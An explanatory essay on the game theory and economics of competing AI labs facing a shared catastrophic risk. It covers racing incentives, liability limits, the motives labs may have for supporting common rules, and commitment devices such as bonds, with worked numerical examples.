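# Common safety rules and self-binding among AI firms that share a global risk

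## What it means for firms to share a risk

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and a lab that releases a stronger model first can take business from the others. Some of the harm these models might do would fall on people outside the labs. A large enough disaster would also ruin the labs, including the careful ones. Economics and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help us analyze whether this shared risk is enough to make competitors accept limits.

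A shared catastrophe is a disaster that any one firm can cause and that destroys value for every firm and for the public. A firm's private stake is the amount it would itself lose in the catastrophe. Firms can respond with a common rule, which is a limit that binds every competitor at once, by agreement or by law, or a single firm can act alone.

### The basic terms

An external cost is harm from a firm's activity that falls on people outside the firm and does not enter its accounts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, uses the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A driver can refuse to buy a car with bad brakes, but a pedestrian hit by that car was never a customer. Without a legal incentive, the maker therefore has less reason to spend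 money on the pedestrian's safety.

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that is hard to keep others from enjoying and that one person can use without leaving less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI, where a company that makes its systems safer pays the full cost while everyone benefits, including its rivals. Companies can therefore free ride, enjoying the safety that others pay for without paying themselves, just as a resident who evades the tax that funds the police still gets their protection.

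Free riding is one source of collective action problems, in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them acted than if none did, but each has a self-interested reason not to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote around 1740 about draining a meadow. Two neighbours can do it because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. The few frontier labs are much closer in number to the two neighbours than to the thousand, which is some reason to expect them to cooperate better than a large group would.

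In a race to the bottom, each firm cuts safety to keep up with its rivals and all end up worse off. Two haulage companies that keep cutting their drivers' rest to deliver sooner may end up with the market shares they started with and more crashes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure in AI, where a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Such races are not universal, though. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Competition can even increase investment in safety. It generally does so in the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), where the competitors are firms that build products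 on a provider's AI model and bear costs when it proves unsafe. This effect depends on costs falling on the firms that pay the provider, so it offers little protection to bystanders.

Self-binding means that a firm deliberately gives up its freedom to act less safely later, much as a guest might hand over the car keys before drinking. Askell and colleagues quote a pledge that OpenAI made in 2018 about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building such AI first. The pledge is self-binding only to the extent that OpenAI would find it hard to break.

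### Four competing firms

In an example with invented numbers, four equal firms compete, and each chooses whether to speed up or hold back. A firm that speeds up takes a total of 10 equally from its three rivals. It also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each firm would lose 400 and the rest of the world would lose 100,000.

The firm's expected loss from speeding up is one percent of 400, or 4. It gains 10, so it is 6 better off. Its rivals can make the same calculation. If all four speed up, each takes 10 from the others and loses 10 to them, so these gains and losses cancel. But the chance of disaster rises by four percentage points, which adds 16 (four percent of 400) to each firm's expected loss compared with all holding back.

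| Rivals that speed up | Result for a firm that holds back | Result for a firm that speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +6 |
| 1 | −7.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −14.7 | −8.7 |
| 3 | −22 | −16 |

In every row, speeding up beats holding back by 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all prefer general restraint to general defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described the same structure in 1916. When everyone else refrains from some harmful act, the one person who commits it gains far more than he loses as a member of the community. Once all four firms have sped up, nobody is free riding, strictly speaking, because no firm is holding back.

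The firms' loss of 16 each is small compared with the loss to the outside world. Each firm's decision to speed up adds 1,000 (one percent of 100,000) to the outside world's expected loss. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms that deploy AI at some risk of a security breach, writes the full expected damage as (1 + *e*)*pL*. Here *pL* is the firm's own expected loss (the probability of a breach times the firm's loss from it), and outsiders lose *e* times as much. The firm weighs only *pL*. In the four-firm example, *e* is 250 even without counting losses to the other three firms.

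### When restraint pays

The result depends on the private stake. If the stake rises from 400 to 1,000, a firm that speeds up gains 10 but also expects to lose 10 from the one point of risk it adds. Above 1,000, each firm holds back out of self-interest, without any rule or promise. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts considers this possibility in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that going fast in AI is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

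An intermediate case has two stable outcomes. Suppose a firm still gains 10 by getting ahead of three cautious rivals but loses 14 by falling behind three fast ones, perhaps because customers leave a laggard for good. Let each firm's private stake be 1,200, so that speeding up adds 12 to its own expected loss. If the others hold back, a firm that speeds up gains 10 and loses 12, so it does better to hold back too. If the others speed up, a firm that holds back avoids the loss of 12 but loses 14, so it does better to speed up too. No firm loses anything if all four hold back, but each has an expected loss of 48 if all four speed up.

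This is an assurance game, in which each firm prefers restraint if the others show it and speed if they do not. (It is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.) Askell and colleagues argue that a firm should cooperate when the expected value of doing so, weighted by the probability that the others cooperate, exceeds the expected value of defecting. For simplicity, assume that the three rivals all make the same choice. Restraint is then better by 2 if they hold back and worse by 2 if they do not, so the firm holds back only if it thinks their restraint is more likely than not. A larger private stake of 1,300 changes these figures to 3 and 1, which lowers the confidence the firm needs to just over one in four.

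Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models a race between two sides, where *W* is the gain from winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* is the loss from disaster, and *q* is the probability that the winner loses control. If the other side pauses, building alone brings (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while pausing brings zero. Building is therefore the better choice only while *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. The sides face a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it, in which an agreement needs proof that the other side is complying more than it needs penalties. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar view of competition between states, which they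 call a trust dilemma.

All these calculations assume that each firm chooses only once. Firms that interact repeatedly can reward restraint and respond to breaches, which makes cooperation more likely.

### What the firms would agree on and what the public needs

So far, speed has only moved money between firms. Suppose the private stake is 400 again, and each firm that speeds up also earns a profit of 20 from new customers, at no rival's expense. If all four speed up, each earns 20 and has an expected loss of 16, so each is 4 better off. If they could sign a contract that no one could break, they would agree to go fast, even though each firm's speeding still costs the world 1,000.

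With the extra profit, firms with a private stake below 500 prefer speed even as a group. Between 500 and 3,000, they would welcome a common rule that slows everyone, but none would slow down alone because a single firm now gains 30 by speeding up. Above 3,000, each firm would slow down even without a rule. These thresholds don't depend on the world's loss of 100,000, so the firms would reach the same agreement if that loss were ten times larger.

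Cooperation among firms can conflict with the public interest. Askell and colleagues give the example of price wars, in which sellers would all be better off if they stopped undercutting one another, but customers benefit from the lower prices. Antitrust law exists partly to keep sellers from agreeing to stop. The interests of firms and the public overlap more on safety, but firms have a reason to cooperate only on as much safety as their own potential losses justify.

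Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds the same gap into a formal race model. The model's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, and Gan notes that it differs from the best rule for society because it leaves out outsiders' losses and customers' benefits. Faster AI could bring cures or cheaper services whose value the labs do not capture, and a fair account for the public would include that value. In the four-firm example, it would have to be about 1,000 per firm to justify the speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, observe that firms would find it easier to sustain a slower pace if they counted social losses. Some people in the labs surely do count them. Askell and colleagues regard the purely profit-driven firm as a worst case, because firms' other motives mostly favour caution.

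### Why a larger disaster may not deter

A shared risk gives a firm reason for restraint only to the extent that the firm can change that risk. Many people overlook this when they expect a sufficiently terrible outcome to restrain anyone who would suffer from it. Suppose three of the four firms have already sped up. Even if the fourth is careful, it faces a three percent chance of losing 400, an expected loss of 12. The only part of the risk relevant to its decision is the fourth percentage point, which it would add by speeding up.

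*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case in which two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster would strike both equally. Each player compares moving first with coming second. The loss from disaster is the same either way, so its size doesn't affect the decision. Under some conditions, players therefore deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

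*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches the opposite conclusion. As Tan summarises it, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes players who have yet to start, while his own describes players whose rival is already accelerating.

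*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains both results in its two-sided model. If the rival pauses, a side that builds creates all the danger itself, and the stake *D* can deter it. If the rival builds, the probability of disaster is *q* whether or not the other side builds too, so *D* cancels and building is the better reply however large *D* is. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a second racer adds danger. Where one reckless firm is enough to create all the risk, the others gain no safety by holding back. In the four-firm example, each racer adds another point of risk, and a large enough stake deters all of them. Separate labs training separate models, each of which might fail in its own way, look more like the four-firm example, although nobody has measured how far their risks add up.

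Tan's result also requires that the winner take almost all of the prize. In 2019, Askell and colleagues thought the case for a definite finish line was speculative and that AI firms might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Firms would then lose less by coming second and gain more by waiting.

### Limited liability

Firms could be held liable for all the damage from a disaster they cause, but a firm cannot pay more than it has, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a firm in the four-firm example could pay for the world's full loss of 100,000, its expected loss would rise from 4 to more than 1,000, and it would not speed up for a gain of 10.

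*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how limited assets weaken a party's incentive to take care. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 the same as one that creates a liability of $30,000, since either takes everything. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely. If a party's assets are low enough, strict liability (payment for any harm caused, whether or not the party was careless) induces no care at all. A negligence rule works somewhat better because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability, and even a fairly poor firm may find that worth the expense.

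The cap is a particular problem for a shared catastrophe. If the 400 that each firm stands to lose is everything it owns, a firm has nothing left after the disaster, and a court judgment adds no further penalty. Tan proposes private liability equal to twice each player's loss from the disaster, which is more than a ruined firm could pay. He accepts that nobody could collect after an existential disaster, but argues that a firm cannot know in advance whether a failure will be that large, so the threat of paying for a smaller one still restrains it. That is a fair point about accidents a firm would survive, but the deterrent still cannot exceed the firm's assets.

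Insurance can raise the cap, within limits. A firm that buys full cover pays for the whole expected harm through its premium, and if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, the firm pays less when it takes more care. Shavell also shows why firms will buy too little insurance. For the party with $30,000, 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy would go toward losses it would not otherwise have to bear. Insurers' capacity is also limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion in damages as an amount insurers could feasibly cover, entirely or mostly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers, and much larger disasters, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost uninsurable.

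## Why a firm may want rules that bind everyone, itself included

Liability and insurance give a lab less reason for caution than the public needs. A lab may still gain from a common rule, even one that limits its own work. It might want to escape a race, protect a reputation it shares with its rivals, prevent a stricter law, burden smaller competitors, or enjoy a benefit open only to members of a scheme. Each of these motives can lead a lab to ask for regulation, but the kind it wants depends on the motive.

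### Relief from racing

The economist Thomas Schelling described this motive in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Most professional ice hockey players at the time played without helmets, partly because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Schelling quotes a player who thought it was foolish to go without a helmet but did so because the others did. The player said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Such a rule would protect players without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

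The four firms in the earlier example are in a similar position. If all four obey a common rule, each avoids the expected loss of 16 that comes from all of them speeding up. If one rival secretly speeds up, a firm that complies expects to lose 7.3. A firm that wants the rule therefore has reason to insist on inspections, and to accept them itself because its rivals also worry that it will cheat.

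The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms racing towards artificial general intelligence divide their resources between speed and safety. Each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter the race. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. On this view, the head of a lab can warn about AI, ask for rules and go on investing billions in the technology without contradiction. The model doesn't prove that any particular lab wants relief from this pressure, since a lab with other motives could ask for the same rules.

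### A reputation that competitors share

An accident at one firm can drive customers away from its rivals too. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of airlines, which all benefit commercially because governments watch safety closely and investigate every incident in detail. Passengers can't check how an airline maintains its aircraft, so their confidence in one airline depends partly on their confidence in flying in general.

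Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains that a group's reputation matters when outsiders know a little about each member and use the group's past to guess the rest. If outsiders could see everything each member had done, they would judge members individually, and if they could see none of it, no member would gain by protecting the group's name.

In Tirole's model, employers offer people a valuable task if they seem honest and a lesser one if they don't. Employers only sometimes discover that a candidate has cheated before. Tirole supposes that the temptation to cheat rises for a single period and that everyone who could give in does. These people have spoiled their records and now gain little from honesty. Employers can't tell newcomers apart from them, so newcomers face the same suspicion and also gain little from honesty. If turnover is slow enough, the group stays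 corrupt long after the first cheats have left. A brief crackdown does not lastingly reduce corruption, although Tirole presents this as an example and does not claim that it holds generally.

A careful lab could therefore want rules for careless ones before an accident damages the whole industry's reputation. But Tirole applies his theory to corruption and to workers inside firms, where an employer can dismiss someone who harms the firm's reputation. A lab can't dismiss a rival, so it needs a law or an association that can exclude the rival. Customers might also blame the lab that had the accident and move to a competitor, since there are only three to six frontier labs and all are well known. Other labs probably suffer most when an accident makes people doubt the technology itself. This motive also applies only to accidents that the industry survives, because a good reputation is worthless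 to a firm that a shared catastrophe has ruined.

### Heading off stricter law

Firms may restrain themselves to avoid a law that would cost them more. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this for pollution. Firms first choose how much to cut, and members of the public then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a law. Campaigning is expensive, so the public may settle for a weaker rule that it gets without a campaign.

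As an invented example, suppose a strict law is worth 100 to the public and a successful campaign for it costs the public 70. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 30 better off. If the firms adopt a voluntary rule worth 31, the law would add only 69, which is less than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. The public gains 31 instead of 30, and the firms avoid the strict law. If the campaign cost 90, a rule worth 11 would be enough to prevent it. If it cost more than 100, the firms would not need to offer anything. If it cost very little, a voluntary rule would have to be almost as strict as the law, and the firms might not adopt one.

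Maxwell and colleagues conclude that when firms successfully pre-empt a law through voluntary restraint, both sides are better off than they would be after a political fight. They found some support for their theory in American data on toxic releases. But the comparison takes the cost of the fight as given, and they also find that voluntary restraint may be further from the best level for society than the law that the fight would have produced.

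How much the firms offer depends on the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that negotiates with a polluter while legislation remains possible, and finds that a higher probability of legislation generally leads to a larger cut in pollution. For instance, a firm that would lose 50 from a law should give up no more than 10 to avoid it if the law has a one in five chance of passing, and up to 40 if the chance is four in five. Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms can't reverse their voluntary steps, perhaps because they have built them into their equipment. A company can withdraw a written policy much more easily, so if it adopted the policy only because of the threat of law, it has little reason to keep the policy once the threat has passed.

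Free riding is a problem here too, because if no law passes, every firm avoids regulation, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Segerson and Miceli find that this makes a voluntary agreement less likely when several firms are involved. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that some firms still have reason to join an industry-wide agreement while others stay out. In the experiments of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A firm that wants to avoid a law therefore has reason to seek a weak rule that covers the whole industry.

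### Raising rivals' costs

A rule that costs a firm money can increase its profits if it costs competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Their condition for this is

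Δ*AC* < Δ*MC* / (1 + *ε* / ((1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ)).

Here Δ*AC* is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, Δ*MC* is the increase in a small firm's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and *σ* is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities *ε* and *ε*ₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market, *ε* is 0.5 and *ε*ₛ is 1, the right-hand side is half of Δ*MC*. A rule that adds 10 to the small firms' marginal cost then benefits the dominant firm if it adds less than 5 to the dominant firm's average cost.

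Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of *Pennington*, an American mining case. An industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for large, mechanised ones. A mandatory product standard can work the same way and may cost the dominant firm almost nothing. This makes it a cheaper way to drive out a rival than selling at a loss.

Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrates on costs that vary with output. Fixed costs also favour large firms. An annual audit costing $50 million would take 0.25% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. The expense could force small firms out of the market and discourage others from entering.

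Salop and Scheffman show that even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits, if newcomers can't enter easily and customers keep buying when prices rise. So a lab's request for a rule that it would also have to obey doesn't show that its motives are unselfish. A selfishly motivated rule might still reduce danger. In the Chicago model, more competitors make the race riskier, so a rule that keeps some of them out could make it safer, though it would do little about risks that come from the leaders.

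### Benefits for members only

Some voluntary schemes reward the firms that join. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash treat such schemes as clubs. Members share benefits that outsiders cannot enjoy, and one member's use leaves no less for the others. They study ISO 14001, an international standard for how a business manages its effects on the environment. Setting up the required system and having an outside auditor check it costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. In return, the business can advertise its membership. Potoski and Prakash compared about 3,700 American facilities and concluded that joining improved compliance with government regulations.

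A club of AI labs might offer a safety label that business customers look for. However, Potoski and Prakash point out that a club does little to distinguish its members if everybody belongs. According to Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, membership also appeals most to firms with middling performance and less to the best and the worst. That is a serious weakness when any one firm can cause a shared catastrophe, because the least careful lab may stay out. Other benefits, such as confidential reports of accidents and near misses at other labs, would remain valuable even if every lab joined.

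### Olson on small groups

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives a general account of when groups provide themselves with a shared benefit. If the benefit is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, a member who receives a fraction *F* of it will pay the full cost alone when *FV* is greater than *C*. A group is therefore more likely to provide the benefit if it has few members or if one member receives a very large share.

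In the four-firm example, one firm's restraint removes one percentage point of risk. With a private stake of 400 each, this reduces the group's expected loss by 16, while the firm that holds back gives up 10. A firm would hold back on its own only if it had more than 62.5% of the combined stake, but each of the four has 25%. If one firm instead had 1,100 of the combined 1,600, speeding up would add 11 to its expected loss, so it would hold back. The other three would still speed up. Olson observed that small members tend to exploit large ones in this way.

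A dominant lab can pay for things everyone then uses, such as published methods for testing models, but it can't make the industry safe by itself.

Olson also considered groups in which no member gains enough to act alone, but which are small enough for members to notice when one stops contributing. He thought such groups might succeed, but only with some coordination or organisation. Three to six frontier labs fit this description fairly well if their stakes are similar. Having few members also has a drawback, because if a rule only works when every lab accepts it, each lab can refuse to join until it gets better terms.

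Olson argued that shared interests are not enough to make a large group cooperate. The group also needs selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on what each member does, such as the benefits of a club. Even a small group of labs may need them, because labs do much of their work in private and may not notice when a rival breaks the rules.

### Ostrom on lasting self-government

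The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule dating from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Anyone could check compliance by counting cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the fine. Ostrom identified eight conditions common to arrangements that lasted.

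| Ostrom's condition | How well three to six frontier labs meet it |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly: today's leaders are easy to name, but new labs can enter |
| Rules that suit local conditions | With difficulty, because the technology changes quickly |
| A say in the rules for those they affect | Labs could have one, but most people at risk are outsiders |
| Monitoring by users, or by people accountable to them | Poorly without inspectors, because much of the work is secret |
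| Penalties that start small and increase | Possible for minor breaches, but useless after a catastrophe |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Possible if the labs set up a body for this |
| Government recognition of the group's right to organise | Uncertain, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors |
| Larger systems built from smaller ones | Necessary, because labs work in several countries |

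Having only a few labs helps with some of these conditions, but monitoring is a major difficulty. The communities Ostrom studied could also adjust their rules after a bad season. Labs can learn from small accidents, but a shared catastrophe might leave nobody able to improve the rules.

Ostrom limited her study to cases in which users could seriously harm one another but not outsiders, and she excluded groups that could act as a cartel and influence market prices. Frontier labs can seriously harm outsiders, and a few of them acting together might well influence prices. Even if the labs met all eight of Ostrom's conditions and so had a durable way to protect their own interests, the public would still need someone else to protect it.

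### What a shared catastrophe changes

Askell and colleagues give five factors that make firms more likely to cooperate on safety. Let *p* be the probability that a firm assigns to its rival's cooperation. The firm's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. The earlier condition for cooperating then becomes

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

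High trust means a high *p*. The other factors concern the payoffs. Shared upside means a high *a*. Low exposure means that a firm loses little by cooperating alone (*b*), and low advantage means that it gains little by defecting alone (*c*). Shared downside means that mutual defection (*d*) is bad for everyone.

The following table applies these factors to two firms. A firm that speeds up takes 10 from its rival. In the last column, speeding up also adds 6 to each firm's expected loss from a shared catastrophe.

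| Outcome for one firm | Factor | No catastrophe possible | Catastrophe possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Shared upside | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | Low exposure | −10 | −16 |
| It speeds up alone | Low advantage | +10 | +4 |
| Both speed up | Shared downside | 0 | −12 |

If no catastrophe is possible, the firms do equally well whether both race or both hold back, so they have no use for a common rule. If a catastrophe is possible, each firm has reason to give up as much as 12 for one. The risk of catastrophe increases the shared downside, leaves the shared upside unchanged, and reduces the advantage of speeding up alone. But it makes exposure worse, because a firm that holds back can lose business to its rival and then suffer from the rival's disaster. Speeding up is still better by 4 whatever the other firm does, so neither firm would slow down alone.

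A shared catastrophe also does not directly create trust, although trust can be decisive. Suppose one reckless firm creates as much danger as two, so that each firm's expected loss from the catastrophe is 40 whether one firm races or both do. The payoffs, in the order of the table, become 0, −50, −30 and −40. A firm should then hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that its rival will too. A worse disaster would lower this threshold, but the firm still would not know what its rival is doing. Askell and colleagues add that firms may disagree about the risk. If a less cautious company sees little danger in racing, a more cautious one has less reason to expect it to cooperate.

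OpenAI's examples show how a rule can change the other factors. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, which reduced the exposure of those that switched, because a company still using lead could not take business from them there. Makers of USB connectors gain little by departing from the standard, because a non-standard plug fits few devices. But an AI model may work just as well for customers if its developer skips a safety test, so a common rule for AI has to add a penalty or keep unsafe products off the market.

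### What each motive predicts

A lab's stated reasons may not reveal its motive, but the details of the rules it supports can.

| Motive | Rules the lab should favour | When its support should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from racing | Strict, verified limits on the leading labs | When a close rival is exempt or can cheat |
| Shared reputation | Minimum standards for the least careful labs | When customers can tell careful labs from careless ones |
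| Heading off law | Weak commitments that labs can revise | When the threat of law fades |
| Raising rivals' costs | Fixed burdens that small firms cannot carry | When small firms receive exemptions |
| Members' benefits | Certification that brings rewards | When outsiders receive the same rewards |

Some proposals fit more than one motive. Requiring expensive tests before the release of any powerful model might give the leading labs relief from racing, but it might also shut out smaller competitors. A lab's response to a proposed exemption for firms far behind the leaders helps to tell these motives apart. A lab that wants relief loses little by accepting the exemption, since those firms put little pressure on it, but a lab that wants to raise rivals' costs has reason to oppose it. If a lab continues to support strict inspections when no legislature is considering a law, it is probably not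 trying to head off legislation.

When the leading lab supports strict limits on the leaders, its motives are harder to interpret. A rule that freezes every lab at its present level would protect its lead, so it might support that rule for commercial reasons. A common ceiling on capability would let the other labs catch up. If the leading lab supports such a ceiling, with inspections, it accepts a commercial loss that is hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

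## How a firm can make a promise of restraint credible

A lab that wants a common rule may wait years for one. In the meantime it can promise restraint, alone or with its rivals, but the promise will not change what the rivals do unless they believe it. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a promise believable because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off.

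### Giving up an option

A firm could gain by having fewer choices. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how, using the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. If he says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. Suppose he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can do no better than accept $16,000.

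The buyer gains only if the seller hears of the bet and responds to it. Otherwise, the buyer has given up his freedom for nothing. The seller could also undo the bet by offering the third person a small sum to cancel it. That person should accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

A promise of restraint needs the same kind of backing as a promise to repay a loan. Schelling points out that corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court.

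### Why a sincere promise may not last

Time inconsistency arises when a plan that is best when it is made is no longer best when it has to be carried out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and intends not to build flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this and build the houses, and the government ends up paying for the defences.

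In symbols, let *S* be the result the government cares about, *x*₁ what people do now, and *π*₂ what the government does later. A good plan takes account of how people's expectations of *π*₂ affect *x*₁, which adds the term

(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × (the effect of *x*₁ on *S*).

By the time the government chooses *π*₂, *x*₁ has already happened, so a government that does what is best from then on ignores this term. It keeps to its original plan only if the term is zero, either because people don't react to what they expect or because their reactions don't matter.

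Suppose the four firms in the earlier example agree to hold back, and three of them cancel their orders for the chips they would need to speed up. The fourth can now gain 6 by breaking its word. If the other three foresee this, they will keep their orders. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even when policymakers are neither stupid nor evil, and they note that a dominant firm in an industry faces the same problem. The leaders of a lab might mean a promise when they make it and still have good reasons to drop it two years later.

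### How rivals respond to one firm's restraint

A firm's promise to slow down can backfire even if everyone believes it, because its rivals may then want to speed up. In that case the firms' speeds are called strategic substitutes. If the rivals would want to slow down too, the speeds are strategic complements. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) used this distinction to work out when an aggressive move helps or hurts the firm that makes it.

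Suppose there are only two labs, and each one that speeds up adds 12 to both labs' expected loss from a shared catastrophe. If both speed up, neither wins business from the other. In one market, a lab that speeds up alone gains 10 and its slower rival loses 14, because customers who leave a laggard don't come back. In another market, a lab that speeds up alone gains 14, because it has a new group of customers to itself, and its slower rival loses 10.

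| The lab binds itself to | Laggards lose customers for good | A lone racer has new customers to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Rival holds back: lab 0, rival 0 | Rival speeds up: lab −22, rival +2 |
| Speed up | Rival speeds up: lab −24, rival −24 | Rival holds back: lab +2, rival −22 |

Commitment devices can make a race worse as well as better. When labs that fall behind lose customers for good, speeds are complements, and a lab does best by binding itself to hold back. When a lab that races alone gets all the new customers, speeds are substitutes, and the lab would rather bind itself to speed, perhaps by placing a huge order for chips that it cannot cancel. Schelling describes a similar commitment, in which a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, so the other driver has to give way.

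In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, companies' speeds are complements, meaning that each company has more reason to move fast when its rivals do. The University of Chicago Harris School explains that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. Labs do seem to speed up in response to rivals. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. This is only one case, and it does not show whether OpenAI would have slowed down if Anthropic had.

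In the original four-firm example, with a private stake of 400, a firm does better by 6 if it speeds up, whatever the others do. A firm that binds itself to hold back therefore gives up 6 without changing what its rivals do.

### Three tests of a promise

Rivals have more reason to believe a firm's promise of restraint if they can observe a breach, if the firm would lose by breaking the promise, and if someone other than the firm can enforce it.

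Whether outsiders can tell if a promise is kept depends partly on its wording. Schelling gives the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", a promise nobody can check. He recommends terms that refer to something visible, even if the limit is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody can check a lab's promise to develop AI carefully either, but outsiders could check a promise not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computing power.

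A commitment can be credible even if it can be revoked. *Commitment Tactics* (2009), a chapter on bargaining theory, considers partial commitments, which a party can revoke by accepting a penalty. For the commitment to hold, the penalty must be greater than what the party would gain by revoking it. The enforcer also needs a reason to insist on the penalty. The third person in the bet on the house has none, because they do better by cancelling the bet for a small payment.

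### Bonds and hostages

A bond is money that a firm hands over and gets back only if it keeps its word. A hostage is something else of value that serves the same purpose. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, describes credible commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, unlike credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

Suppose all four firms post bonds with a neutral holder. A firm that speeds up alone gains 6, so a bond of 7 is enough to deter it if inspectors catch every breach. If they catch only half, the bond has to be more than 12. The holder could pay a forfeited bond to the firms that kept their word. Each of them expects to lose 7.3 when one rival speeds up, so a bond of 22 would fully compensate all three. Those firms would then have a reason to make false allegations, so someone else should decide whether a breach has occurred.

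A firm should lose its bond for breaking the rule, whether or not a disaster follows, because losing the bond adds little punishment if a disaster has already ruined the firm. Schelling similarly suggests that a threat may have to penalise people for carrying weapons rather than for using them.

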